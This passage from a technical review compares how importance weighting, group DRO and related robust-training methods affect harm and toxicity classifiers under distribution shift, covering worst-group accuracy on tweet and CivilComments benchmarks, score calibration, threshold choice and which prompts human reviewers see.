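3. If no training input is a combination of the others, exactly one such change makes the model fit every label.
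4. If the training error goes to zero, the parameters must end up there, whatever the weights were along the way.

In a small example, two prompts each have three features: one for plain wording, one for coded wording and one for a word they share. The first prompt is (1, 0, 1) with a target score of +1, for harmful, and the second is (0, 1, 1) with a target of −1, for benign. When training starts from zero, the parameters end at (1, −1, 0), the first input minus the second, because this is the only combination of the two inputs that fits both targets. If the second prompt has 15 times the weight of the first, the first update pushes the parameter for the shared word below zero, so a new prompt containing only that word leans towards benign. Further training brings the parameter back to zero, which removes the effect of the weight.

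Zhai and colleagues demonstrated this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, and a linear model with 784 parameters. They trained the model separately with average loss, fixed weights and group DRO. In all three cases, the training loss went to zero and the parameters converged to the same values. This example illustrates the algebra but provides no evidence about how large the effect is in a working classifier.

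Zhai and colleagues prove that, for very wide neural networks trained on squared error, the difference between the reweighted and average-loss models' outputs shrinks to zero as the width grows. Harm classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which never reaches zero, so the parameters keep growing. In a linear model, the direction of the parameters then converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary leaves the widest gap to the nearest examples on either side. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, analyse this convergence under importance weighting, and Zhai and colleagues extend the linear result to weights that change during training, provided that the weights converge to values above zero. Their approximation for wide networks fails when the parameters grow without limit, so for cross-entropy they prove a version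 for these networks only when training penalises parameter changes.

In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) give a simple explanation of why the weights do not affect the final classifier. Giving a coded prompt a weight of 15 is the same as putting 15 copies of it in the training data. The copies all lie at the same point, so the boundary with the widest gap does not move.

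Experiments in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) prompted this theory. Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected the classifications early in training, but after 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), the share of images classified as dogs showed no clear link to the weights. Mislabelling 5% of the training images made little difference, because the networks could fit the wrong labels too.

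Removing examples had a lasting effect, unlike weighting them. When Byrd and Lipton discarded most images of one class, the networks assigned more test images to the other class, and weighting the loss to correct the imbalance did not undo this. An operator who wants coded prompts to count for more in a long training run could therefore discard some plain prompts instead of giving them less weight, but would lose labelled data.

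### Ways to make the weights last

Under these theorems, the weights lose their effect only if the model fits the training data almost perfectly, so one remedy is to prevent such a close fit. Sagawa and colleagues tried this with a much stronger L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, and separately by stopping training after a few epochs. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new photographs.

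| Dataset and remedy | Average loss | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Birds, early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Celebrities, strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Celebrities, early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |

The remedies made average-loss training worse, which exaggerates the differences between it and group DRO. With standard settings and long training, average-loss training had reached 60.0% on birds and 41.1% on celebrities. Group DRO's best results are still 26 and 47 points higher.

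The penalty has to be strong. Zhai and colleagues prove that if a wide network trained on squared error with the penalty still reaches a training loss below a small value ε, its outputs differ from those of the unpenalised average-loss model by at most an amount proportional to √ε. In the six-image example, all three methods ended with the same parameters under a penalty of 0.1, while a penalty of 10 kept their parameters different and stopped the training loss from reaching zero. The type of regularisation also matters. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty restored some of the effect of the weights, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. On MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues found that a stronger L2 penalty did not help the language model BERT, but early stopping did.

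These remedies make the weights harder to interpret. The effect of a weight also depends on the penalty and the number of epochs, so the trained classifier may suit a different mix from the one the operator guessed. Byrd and Lipton ask how to choose the penalty to get the right amount of weighting, but they don't offer an answer.

Wang and colleagues change the loss function instead. An example's margin is how far it lies on the correct side of the boundary, and cross-entropy falls exponentially as the margin grows. If two training examples share no features and one has a weight of 15, its margin under cross-entropy ends up larger by about log 15, or 2.7. Both margins keep growing, so this fixed difference becomes negligible relative to them. Under a loss that falls like 1/margin, the weighted example's margin stays about 2.5 times as large as the other's, however long training continues.

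In Wang and colleagues' image tests, this weighted loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9 percentage points. With early stopping, it was clearly better on cats and dogs but only similar or slightly better on celebrity photographs. The weights that worked best were not density ratios. For one simplified kind of label shift, in which one class is τ times as common as the other in training and equally common afterwards, the weight should in theory be about τ³ instead of τ, so a tenfold imbalance would need a weight of 1,000. The experiments used smaller powers, 1.5 and 2, because larger ones made training unstable. The weights remain effective with this method, but they no longer simply equal the expected change in a prompt's frequency.

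### Does a fine-tuned guard train for long enough?

Developers usually build a language-model guard by fine-tuning an existing model, often for only a few epochs. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning, a task that typically takes three or four epochs. With the more extreme weights, the share of pairs judged equivalent took over 100 epochs to settle. A guard fine-tuned for one or two epochs would probably stop training while the weights still had a considerable effect. Kimura and Hino also note that after a finite number of training steps, the weights can still matter by affecting the margin and the balance between the old data and the target.

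The number of epochs is only a rough guide, since a large model may fit a small dataset quickly and a repetitive one even faster. The operator can check directly by tracking each group's training loss. If the loss on the 200 coded prompts is close to zero, a weight of 15 adds almost nothing to the total loss, and group DRO has little left to reduce. If it is still well above zero, the choice of weights can change the classifier. A linear probe that reads 4,000 activations and trains on 10,000 prompts has fewer parameters than examples, so the argument from the three-feature case does not apply to it.

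Loukas and colleagues give a different reason to fine-tune lightly. They show that the worst-case error over all sufficiently spread-out distributions is at most the training error plus twice the distance that fine-tuning moves the model. The bound applies to a randomly chosen model and assumes that before fine-tuning the two labels are equally likely for every input, so the error rate starts at 50%. Reducing the training error to 5% requires a distance of at least 0.9, which makes the bound at least 185%. Error can't exceed 100%, so the theorem guarantees nothing for an accurate two-label classifier, although light fine-tuning may still help in practice.

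Zhai and colleagues accept that these methods can beat average-loss training on some easy tasks if training is stopped early, but they cite benchmark studies in which the methods brought no significant improvement on realistic shifts even with early stopping. None of the experiments on whether the weights' effect fades during training used a harm classifier or prompts from different dates. The closest used BERT to classify pairs of sentences. The methods did produce different classifiers when used to fine-tune at least one toxicity model, so they need not end up with the same classifier on this kind of task. Whether the difference is an improvement depends on the text the classifier is later used on.

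## What happened when both methods were tried on toxic and abusive text?

Researchers have tested many kinds of worst-case training on toxic text, but few of the tests include reweighting to a chosen target. Most studies train and test classifiers on the same collection of tweets or comments and score each group separately. This shows how well a classifier would perform if the group proportions changed, but gives much less evidence about how it would perform on new wording.

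### Tweets grouped by dialect and label

Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig made the widest comparison of uncertainty sets in *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios* (2022). They fine-tuned BERT on FDCL18, a set of about 100,000 tweets labelled normal (54%), abusive (27%), spam (14%) or hateful (5%). They defined the groups as in their earlier paper, *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021). An automatic classifier sorted the tweets into four varieties of English (White-aligned, African American, Hispanic and other), and combining these with the four labels gives 16 groups. Groups with fewer than 100 test tweets are treated as a single group.

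The table gives averages over five runs, with the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy.

| Training method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 19.6% ± 7.0 | 81.6% |
| χ² ball | 15.7% ± 2.6 | 81.6% |
| KL ball | 17.5% ± 6.4 | 81.2% |
| CVaR | 11.2% ± 7.6 | 69.2% |
| Group DRO on automatically found topics | 16.5% ± 5.5 | 80.5% |
| Learned adversary, 2021 version | 30.3% ± 10.1 | 79.9% |
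| Learned adversary, 2022 version | 53.5% ± 1.7 | 76.6% |
| Group DRO on the true groups | 55.2% ± 4.0 | 72.4% |

The χ², KL and CVaR methods, which reweight individual tweets by their loss, all scored lower than average-loss training on the worst group, although the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The 2022 learned adversary came close to group DRO on the true groups without using group labels in training or tuning. No method in the comparison reweighted the tweets to match a guessed target.

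Every tweet in a group has the same correct label, so accuracy on the group is the share of its tweets that get that label. A classifier can therefore raise its lowest group accuracy by assigning rare labels more often, though this somewhat lowers accuracy on tweets with common labels. Labeling a hateful tweet as abusive also counts as a mistake, even though a harm classifier would flag both kinds, so the low accuracies may overstate how much harm the models would miss.

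Whether the robust models are worth their lower average accuracy depends on how much the mix of tweets changes. Suppose next month's tweets are the old mix plus extra tweets from the group that average-loss training handles worst. The 2022 adversary's classifier gets at least about 53.5% of that group right, so it is more accurate overall than average-loss training by the time the extra tweets make up about 13% of the total. Group DRO is more accurate by the time they make up about 20%.

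### How the learned adversary chooses its weights

In the 2021 version, called P-DRO, the adversary is a language model that gives a joint probability to each tweet and its label. Before training starts, a copy of this model learns the original distribution. Each example's weight is an estimated density ratio, the adversary's probability divided by the copy's. During training, the adversary learns to give higher probability to examples where the classifier's loss is high. The method needs several approximations to keep training stable, and the operator has to choose three extra settings.

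The 2022 version, RP-DRO, drops the language model and learns the ratio directly. A second network, similar to the classifier, reads a tweet and its label and outputs a number fᵢ. In each batch of training examples, the weights are

rᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ).

If four tweets have outputs of 0, 0, 0 and 1, their weights are about 0.17, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.48. The adversary adjusts its parameters to increase

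Σᵢ rᵢ ℓᵢ − τ · Σᵢ rᵢ log rᵢ,

while the classifier adjusts its own to reduce the first sum, the weighted loss. The second sum penalises uneven weights, and a larger τ keeps them closer to equal. Both networks take one step at a time, together. The main cost is training the second network.

With a KL ball, each example's weight depends only on its loss. The learned adversary has to compute weights from the text and label, which should make it harder to give high weight to scattered labelling mistakes. Michel and colleagues tested this idea on film reviews.

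The researchers used a version of a sentiment dataset in which 95% of negative reviews and 5% of positive ones begin with "so,". The added word does not change what a review means, but a classifier can learn it as a sign of a negative review. Accuracy on the worst group was 2.2% with average-loss training, 28.1% with the KL ball, 50.7% with the 2022 adversary and 67.7% with group DRO on the true groups. Replacing 10% of the training labels with random ones lowered average accuracy by around 20 points for the KL, χ² and CVaR methods and by around 5 for the learned adversary. Positive reviews beginning with "so,", the group the classifier had neglected, made up 9% of the tenth of validation reviews with the highest losses and 26% of the tenth that the learned adversary weighted most.

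In a small simulated task, worst-group accuracy fell when the adversary took many steps for each step of the classifier, and it fell further with larger adversaries. Michel and colleagues suggest that updating both networks together stops the adversary from settling on noisy or very difficult examples. If so, the method works partly because the adversary does not find the true worst case. The training loss would then not be an upper bound on the loss over the uncertainty set.

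### Group DRO and reweighting on CivilComments

CivilComments is a large dataset of public comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. Most research on worst-group accuracy uses the version in WILDS, a 2021 collection of benchmarks for distribution shift. That version has 16 groups, which pair each label with each of eight identities that a comment may mention: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religion, Black and white.

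Low worst-group accuracy on this dataset can mean that a classifier flags too many non-toxic comments. In an audit of one classifier, *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) found the lowest accuracy, 44.0%, on non-toxic comments that mention Black people. The classifier wrongly flagged the other 56% as toxic.

The simplest form of reweighting here is balancing, which trains as though every group, or each of the two labels, were equally common. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) balanced the data either by reweighting the examples or by discarding some from the larger groups. On several standard datasets, balancing matched the worst-group accuracy of the leading methods of the time, trained faster and had no extra settings to tune.

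A newer method chooses the target more freely. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, propose POTER, which works in four steps:

1. Choose a target mix of groups, favouring the rare ones, and build it from validation examples with known groups.
2. Represent every example by an embedding, and find the cheapest way to move the training set onto the target set without mixing labels.
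3. For each training example, calculate fᵢ, a number that is higher if giving the example more weight would make the move more expensive.
4. Train once with weights proportional to exp(−fᵢ/τ).

This is reweighted training with a target the researcher sets by hand. The weights also vary within a group, whereas the earlier example gave every coded prompt a weight of 15. Old coded prompts that more closely resembled the target would count for more.

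The table gives the results that Jo and colleagues list for CivilComments. The last column, calculated as for the tweets, gives the share of extra worst-group comments at which each method would overtake average-loss training.

| Method | Groups known for | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy | Extra share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | Nothing | 58.6% | 92.1% | – |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 69.0% | 89.9% | 17% |
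| POTER | Validation | 71.0% | 89.9% | 15% |
| LEIA | Validation | 72.9% | 90.9% | 8% |

POTER beat group DRO by two points on the worst group with the same average accuracy. Of these experiments on toxic text, this is the closest to a direct comparison of the two methods. However, the researchers chose the target to do well on the measure they reported, and their validation examples came from the test distribution. An operator guessing next month's prompts would have neither advantage, so the result does not show what happens when a guess about the future is wrong.

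Jo and colleagues also tested both methods with wrong training labels, but only on images. With 30% of the labels flipped on the bird photographs, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 52.2%, and POTER's from 90.9% to 85.3%. POTER measures similarity to a correctly labelled reference set, so a mislabelled photograph usually gets a low weight. This weakness of group DRO is relevant to harm classifiers because toxicity labels often depend on an annotator's judgement. To get POTER's protection, the operator would need a correctly labelled reference set.

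LEIA, which Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) have since renamed MARLA, combines features of worst-case and reweighted training. It starts with a classifier trained on average loss and runs it on held-out labelled examples. Each example gets a weight proportional to exp(γ · (1 − p)), where p is the probability the classifier gives the correct label, so examples it handles badly count for more. The method then finds the few directions in the classifier's internal representation along which these weighted examples vary most, and trains a small correction restricted to those directions. The weights resemble those of a KL ball, but they have an upper limit because 1 − p cannot exceed 1, which limits the influence of any confident mistake or wrong label. As in reweighted training, the weights stay fixed once calculated.

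### How far the results depend on group labels for tuning

A method that ignores group labels during training can still benefit if the researcher uses them to choose its settings and decide when to stop. Michel and colleagues measured this in 2021 by tuning the same methods with and without group labels on the validation tweets. The table gives worst-group accuracy on FDCL18.

| Training method | Tuned without group labels | Tuned with group labels |
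|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 19.6% | 34.1% |
| KL ball | 17.5% | 43.1% |
| Learned adversary, 2021 version | 30.3% | 47.6% |

Adding group labels improved the results of average-loss training more than switching to the learned adversary without labels did. The labels also reversed the ranking of the KL ball and average-loss training, though the KL ball's average accuracy fell to 69.5%. Idrissi and colleagues likewise concluded that group information matters much more for selecting a model than for training it.

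Tuning with group labels did not always improve results. On DWMW17, a set of 25,000 tweets labelled hate speech, offensive or neither, the 2021 adversary scored 69.1% on the worst group when tuned without group labels and 63.1% when tuned with them. Small groups may have made the validation scores unreliable. Both results were still better than average-loss training, which scored about 53% with or without group labels in tuning. The classifier was a small recurrent network, an older design than BERT.

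To tune without group labels, Michel and colleagues save adversaries from different points in training and choose the classifier whose highest validation loss across them is lowest. They ignore adversaries whose KL divergence from the original data exceeds log 10, so an adversary can put all its weight on as little as one tenth of the data. With a similar rule, the 2022 method reached 53.5% on FDCL18, higher than any of the three methods in the table above when tuned with group labels.

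Gourabathina and colleagues ran a related test on CivilComments with BERT, varying how much the researcher knows about the groups. With no group information, they chose settings by accuracy on whichever label the classifier handled worse. With partial information, they knew about only one identity (Black, LGBTQ or Muslim). The scores are always for the worst-scoring of all the groups.

| Method | No groups known | One identity known | All groups known |
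|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 63.2% | 48.0% | 63.2% |
| Retraining on balanced labels | 67.8% | 61.5–63.1% | 68.5% |
| CVaR | 62.9% | 55.8–57.1% | 68.7% |
| MARLA | 71.6% | 65.2–66.8% | 72.9% |

Without group information, CVaR did no better than average-loss training, but it gained almost six points when the researchers tuned it on all the groups. Retraining the classifier's final stage on equal amounts of toxic and non-toxic text gained less than one point with the same information. MARLA gained 1.3 points.

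The middle column is not comparable with the other two. Average-loss training has an average accuracy of 92.3% in that column and 85.4% in the others, so the models are different and make a different trade-off. With the 58.6% that Jo and colleagues list included, the reported worst-group accuracy of average-loss training on CivilComments spans 15 points. That spread is larger than group DRO's advantage over average-loss training in the previous table, so scores from separate papers are a poor basis for ranking methods.

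*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) points out that balancing only the labels has the advantage of requiring no knowledge of groups. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group* (2023) tested label balancing by retraining only a network's last layer. Averaged over four datasets, it reached 94% of the worst-group accuracy of a method that also used group labels. Without balancing, the figure was 76%. For a harm classifier, balancing the labels assumes that half of future inputs will be harmful. This is a poor assumption for most services, but balancing can still reduce mistakes on neglected groups.

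Good group labels are also rarely available in practice, according to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026). In that study, accuracy on the smallest groups was as low as 20% when an automatic method produced the labels. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) show in theory and in experiments that errors in group labels reduce the benefit of balancing the groups, whether by discarding examples or by reweighting. An automatic classifier also produced the dialect labels on the tweets, though those labels correlate strongly with self-reported race.

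An operator preparing for new phrasing has an even harder problem, because the relevant group has no validation examples yet. The results without group labels are therefore the better guide. There, the 2022 learned adversary did well on one set of tweets, but CVaR did not help on either dataset.

### What identity and dialect groups can show about new phrasing

Identity groups are defined by whom a comment mentions, and dialect groups by the variety of English it resembles. They show how a classifier treats a harmless feature that often occurs alongside harmful labels, but neither is a new way of making a harmful request. The same problem can affect benign prompts. If most training prompts about a certain chemical are harmful, a classifier may flag students who start asking about it for an exam. The film reviews beginning with "so," are closer to a change in phrasing, but their training data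 still contained some examples of every combination of phrase and label.

A more useful test for an unknown future is to leave some groups out of training and measure how well the classifier does on them. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that group DRO can fail in this situation. Any set of at least two groups contains one for which, when it is left out, either average-loss training is already among the best solutions for the remaining groups, or some group DRO solution is worse than average-loss training on the omitted group, or both.

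The theorem proves that some omission from the operator's list can be harmful, but not that every omission is. The three candidate classifiers from the earlier example show both cases. If the operator leaves out plain requests, group DRO picks the even classifier, which has a 10% error rate on them, compared with 2% for the specialist that average-loss training picks. If the operator leaves out coded prompts instead, group DRO picks the compromise, which has a 30% error rate on them, compared with the specialist's 40%.

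Gourabathina and colleagues designed a simulation to produce the problem. They gave the known groups a misleading feature that pointed the opposite way in the unknown group, and group DRO gave the unknown group no weight. With one to four known groups, group DRO was 6 to 40 points less accurate on the unknown group than average-loss training.

Results on CivilComments were more encouraging. When only one identity was known in training, group DRO scored between 62.9% and 66.7% on the worst of all the groups, compared with 48.0% for average-loss training. Using one identity in training therefore seems to help with others. However, most of this gain may come from balancing the labels, because retraining on balanced labels scored 61.5% to 63.1% on the same test without using any identity in training. Group DRO beat this retraining by about four points when the known identity was Black and two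 when it was Muslim, but not when it was LGBTQ. Its scores also varied by two to four points between runs.

The omitted identities still appeared in the training comments, and only their group labels were missing. This is similar to an operator having 200 coded prompts without noticing that they form a group, rather than users adopting a code that the classifier has never seen.

### Moving from one toxicity dataset to another

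Testing on text from a different source better approximates unfamiliar wording. *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents BOSS, a benchmark in which classifiers are trained on Civil Comments and tested on three other datasets. AdvCivil contains Civil Comments text that an automated procedure altered to mislead a classifier. Implicit Hate contains tweets, many of which express hate without the usual explicit words. ToxiGen contains subtly toxic statements about 13 minority groups, written by the language model GPT-3.

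Yuan and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning of the language model T5 with several methods meant to improve robustness. Two of these methods are related to worst-case training, though none was group DRO or reweighting to a target. Focal loss gives less weight to examples the classifier already handles well. FreeLB slightly changes the embeddings to increase the loss and trains on the result, much like the Wasserstein methods described earlier.

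| Training method | Civil Comments | AdvCivil | Implicit Hate | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 87.2% | 57.5% | 63.8% | 68.8% |
| Focal loss | 87.1% | 57.7% | 62.3% | 67.7% |
| FreeLB | 85.6% | 63.6% | 62.2% | 68.0% |

Average-loss training scored 18 to 30 points lower when the source of the text changed, and neither alternative reduced that drop on Implicit Hate or ToxiGen. FreeLB gained six points on AdvCivil, where the new text consists of altered versions of familiar comments, the kind of change a method based on small perturbations should handle best. However, another table in the same paper gives the ordinary fine-tuned model 50.7% on AdvCivil. The two figures for that model differ by as much as FreeLB gained, so the improvement may not be reliable.

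Yuan and colleagues made the benchmark severe on purpose, choosing test datasets that differed in meaning from the training data and caused large drops in accuracy. The datasets were probably also labeled under different definitions of toxicity, so part of each drop may come from the change in definition.

A larger fine-tuned model helped only a little. A 3-billion-parameter T5, fine-tuned on the same comments, scored 60.8% on AdvCivil, 63.1% on Implicit Hate and 70.6% on ToxiGen. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a general-purpose model now several generations old, scored 80.6%, 52.7% and 72.8% from instructions alone. It was far better than the fine-tuned classifiers on AdvCivil's altered comments but worse on Implicit Hate.

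Choosing models by their accuracy on old data could even lower their accuracy on altered text. Yuan and colleagues varied model size, the amount of training data and training time, and found that classifiers with higher accuracy on Civil Comments tended to have lower accuracy on AdvCivil. They suggest that these classifiers relied more on superficial patterns in the original comments, which the alterations removed.

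## What does each method do to scores, thresholds and human review?

The comparisons so far have counted right and wrong verdicts, but operators also use the scores to set a threshold and to choose which prompts a person should review. A training method can make the scores misleading for both purposes even if it barely changes the ranking of prompts.

### When good ranking still gives mostly wrong flags

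The usual measure of ranking is AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random benign one, with ties counting as half. Unlike AUC, the reviewers' workload depends on how common harmful prompts are.

Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 0.1% are harmful, and its classifier catches 90% of those at a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 900 harmful prompts and 9,990 benign ones, so only 8% of its flags are correct. Its AUC would be 0.945 even if it gave only two scores, one for flagged prompts and one for the rest. If 0.3% of prompts are harmful, the same classifier flags about 12,700 prompts, and 21% of those flags are correct. For half the flags to be correct when 0.1% of prompts are harmful, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.09% while the classifier still caught 90%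 of harmful prompts.

AUC also ignores the size of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) points out that AUC measures how well a model would perform if its scores were ideally calibrated, not how well it performs with the scores it actually gives. The common measure of calibration is expected calibration error. It groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between each bin's average confidence and its share of correct predictions, weighted by bin size. A classifier can have a low calibration error and still be useless. If 0.1% of prompts are harmful, a classifier that scores every prompt 0.001 is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

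### How class weights distort scores

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a prompt x is harmful are

p(harmful | x) / p(benign | x) = [p(x | harmful) / p(x | benign)] · π / (1 − π),

where π is the overall share of harmful prompts. Under label shift only π changes. If training used a share π and the target has a share π′, the corrected score s′ therefore satisfies

log[s′/(1 − s′)] = log[s/(1 − s)] + log[π′/(1 − π′)] − log[π/(1 − π)].

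If the weights make the two classes count equally, π is 0.5 regardless of the class balance in the data, and the last term is zero. A score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9. If the true rate is 0.1%, the correction multiplies those odds by about 0.001, giving a probability of about 0.9%.

| True share of harmful prompts | Actual chance of harm at a score of 0.9 | Score at which half the prompts are harmful |
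|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.5 |
| 1% | 8.3% | 0.99 |
| 0.3% | 2.6% | 0.997 |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.999 |

Medical data show the same distortion. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) trained logistic regressions on 2,695 patients with ovarian tumours, 19% of them malignant. They balanced the classes by discarding benign cases, duplicating malignant ones or generating synthetic ones. AUC stayed at 0.79 to 0.80, but the balanced models' log-odds were too high by 1.3 to 1.5, close to the 1.44 the formula predicts. Lowering the unbalanced model's threshold from 0.5 to 0.19 caught about as many malignant tumours as balancing did, with a similar false-positive rate. In simulations, refitting only the model's intercept (the constant added to every log-odds) on the original data removed nearly all of the overestimate.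 The study did not test text data or neural networks.

Reweighting doesn't always distort scores this way. Density ratios for a pure covariate shift change how much a prompt counts, but not the share of harmful labels among identical prompts, so a flexible enough classifier would keep the same scores. The distortion comes from weights that depend on the label, including group weights when the groups combine wording with the label. If group DRO ends up giving each harmful coded prompt four times the weight of each benign coded one, a coded prompt with a 20% chance of being harmful gets a score of 0.5. Plain prompts might need a different correction, and the weights change during training, so the operator can't take the correction directly from a setting.

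### Choosing a threshold needs a guess too

When scores are calibrated, the relative severity of the two kinds of error determines the threshold. If missing a harmful prompt is 99 times as bad as flagging a benign one, the operator should flag any prompt with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. On the uncorrected scores of a class-balanced classifier, the equivalent threshold is 0.91 if 0.1% of prompts are harmful and 0.77 if 0.3% are. Flores and colleagues note that a classifier needs to be calibrated only at the threshold when the severity of each error and the rate of harmful prompts are known, but over a range of scores, here 0.77 to 0.91, when the rate is uncertain.

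The correction requires the target's harmful share, so it is as much a guess as the training weights are. It is easier to revise, because a new guess takes no retraining. With unlabelled prompts from the target, the operator can also estimate the share. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, use a procedure that Saerens and colleagues proposed in 2002:

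1. Start with the share of harmful examples in the training data.
2. Correct every new prompt's score for the current estimate of the share.
3. Average the corrected scores to get the next estimate, and repeat until it settles.

Suppose the classifier that catches 90% at a 1% false-positive rate was trained on balanced classes, and 0.3% of new prompts are harmful. The estimated harmful share starts at 50%, falls to 10.3%, 2.3% and 1.1% in the first three rounds, and eventually reaches 0.3%. Alexandari and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the most likely share. On image datasets, it did better than Lipton and colleagues' confusion-matrix method when the scores were well calibrated. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) also stresses that overconfident scores need calibrating first. In a simulated example in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for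 classification under label shift* (2021), recalibrating with estimated class weights worked almost as well as using the true ones.

Like the confusion-matrix method, this procedure can count new benign wording as a rise in harm. When harm is rare, even a slight change in the false-positive rate matters. If the harmful share stays at 0.1% but the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 1.2%, the procedure would estimate the share at 0.32% from flags alone. The operator would then lower the threshold when benign users were already getting more false flags.

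### Scores from all three training methods on Civil Comments

Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, measured how average-loss training, reweighting and group DRO affect scores. Surana used 200,000 Civil Comments, 8% of them toxic, to train DistilBERT, a small encoder, on 160,000 comments, with 20,000 each for validation and testing. Each comment was grouped by its label and the first identity it mentions. Reweighting gave these groups equal total weight, with individual weights capped at 50, so it aimed for a balanced mix of groups rather than a forecast of the future mix.

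AUC was 0.940 for average-loss training, 0.926 for reweighting and 0.928 for group DRO. Calibration error differed far more, at 0.013, 0.042 and 0.134 in the same order. The table gives the error on comments that mention no identity, then how much higher or lower it was on comments mentioning each identity.

| Comments | Number in test | Average loss | Reweighted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
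| No identity | 18,217 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.118 |
| White | 276 | +0.077 | +0.232 | +0.017 |
| Black | 146 | +0.085 | +0.230 | +0.027 |
| Muslim | 247 | +0.061 | +0.092 | −0.014 |
| Christian | 474 | +0.032 | +0.049 | −0.008 |
| Jewish | 83 | +0.134 | +0.160 | +0.011 |
| Female | 566 | +0.029 | +0.069 | +0.007 |
| Male | 506 | +0.033 | +0.085 | +0.010 |
| Gay or lesbian | 129 | +0.087 | +0.153 | −0.004 |

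Average-loss training looked well calibrated overall because most comments mention no identity, but it was less well calibrated on those that do. Reweighting widened this gap for every identity, and roughly tripled it for comments mentioning white or Black people. Group DRO nearly closed the gaps, but only because it was badly calibrated on the other comments too.

The smaller gaps are partly noise. Surana used 15 bins, so 83 comments average five or six per bin. If a perfectly calibrated classifier scores five comments at 0.2, the gap between that score and the share that turn out toxic averages 0.13 by chance. This chance gap is smaller when most scores are close to zero, but it always raises the measured error. Reweighting's effect on comments mentioning white people is too large to be explained by chance gaps, because the 95% interval for reweighting (0.182 to 0.288) is well above the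 one for average-loss training (0.064 to 0.144). The overall figure for group DRO is also doubtful, because it exceeds the average of the group errors weighted by size (about 0.12), which should not happen with the same bins.

Both robust methods also produced very confident mistakes. The next table gives the share of benign comments that scored above 0.99.

| Benign comments mentioning | Average loss | Reweighted | Group DRO |
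|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 0% | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| Muslims | 0% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Gay or lesbian people | 0% | 4.3% | 2.1% |

A platform that automatically removed everything scoring above 0.99 would have deleted these comments. One said that police shoot white people about half as often as Black people; its score rose from 0.68 with average-loss training to 0.99 with reweighting and 0.98 with group DRO. But the 3.8% represents at most ten comments mentioning white people, and some labels are debatable, such as the "benign" label on a comment that refers to "Nazi scum".

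Reweighting helped with most benign comments mentioning white people. Their mean score fell from 0.214 to 0.129, although the share scoring above 0.9 rose from 0.5% to 10.4%. Class balance alone can't explain this, because it would raise all the scores. The chance that a toxic comment mentioning no identity outranked a benign one mentioning white people (the AUC) rose from 0.780 to 0.884 with reweighting and 0.866 with group DRO. But the AUC for toxic comments mentioning white people against benign comments mentioning no identity fell from 0.948 to 0.830 with reweighting and 0.855 with group DRO. This trade-off resembles the one between worst-group and average accuracy on the same dataset.

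Separate thresholds for each identity did not fix the errors. With average-loss training, they lowered the excess error rate from 19.9 to 19.7 points on comments mentioning white people and raised it from 9.3 to 11.2 points on comments mentioning Muslims.

Surana tested one small model with one setting of each method, on comments from the same collection as the training data. The group DRO run is a particularly weak example of worst-case training. Comments that mentioned no identity still held 83% of the group weight after Surana cut the step size to a tenth of its original value, so the adversary put little emphasis on the rare groups. Surana tested only the average-loss model on HateXplain, a set of social media posts, where its AUC fell to 0.564. Part of that drop may come from a change in definition, because posts that were offensive but not hateful counted as benign there.

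### Which prompts should reviewers see?

Reviewers can be sent the cases with the highest scores, or a system can use deferral, where the classifier decides the cases it is confident about and people decide the rest. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) simulated a moderator with limited time. In the simulation, sending the moderator the most uncertain comments worked better than sending those with the highest toxicity scores, across several models and levels of review capacity.

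That advice depends on whether the scores have been corrected for the actual share of harmful prompts. Suppose 0.1% of all prompts are harmful and the scores come from balanced training without correction. Only about one in a thousand prompts scored near 0.5 is then harmful, while the prompts that are really uncertain score around 0.999. Reviewers who check scores near 0.5 would spend their time on benign prompts, and the uncertain ones would be treated as confident cases.

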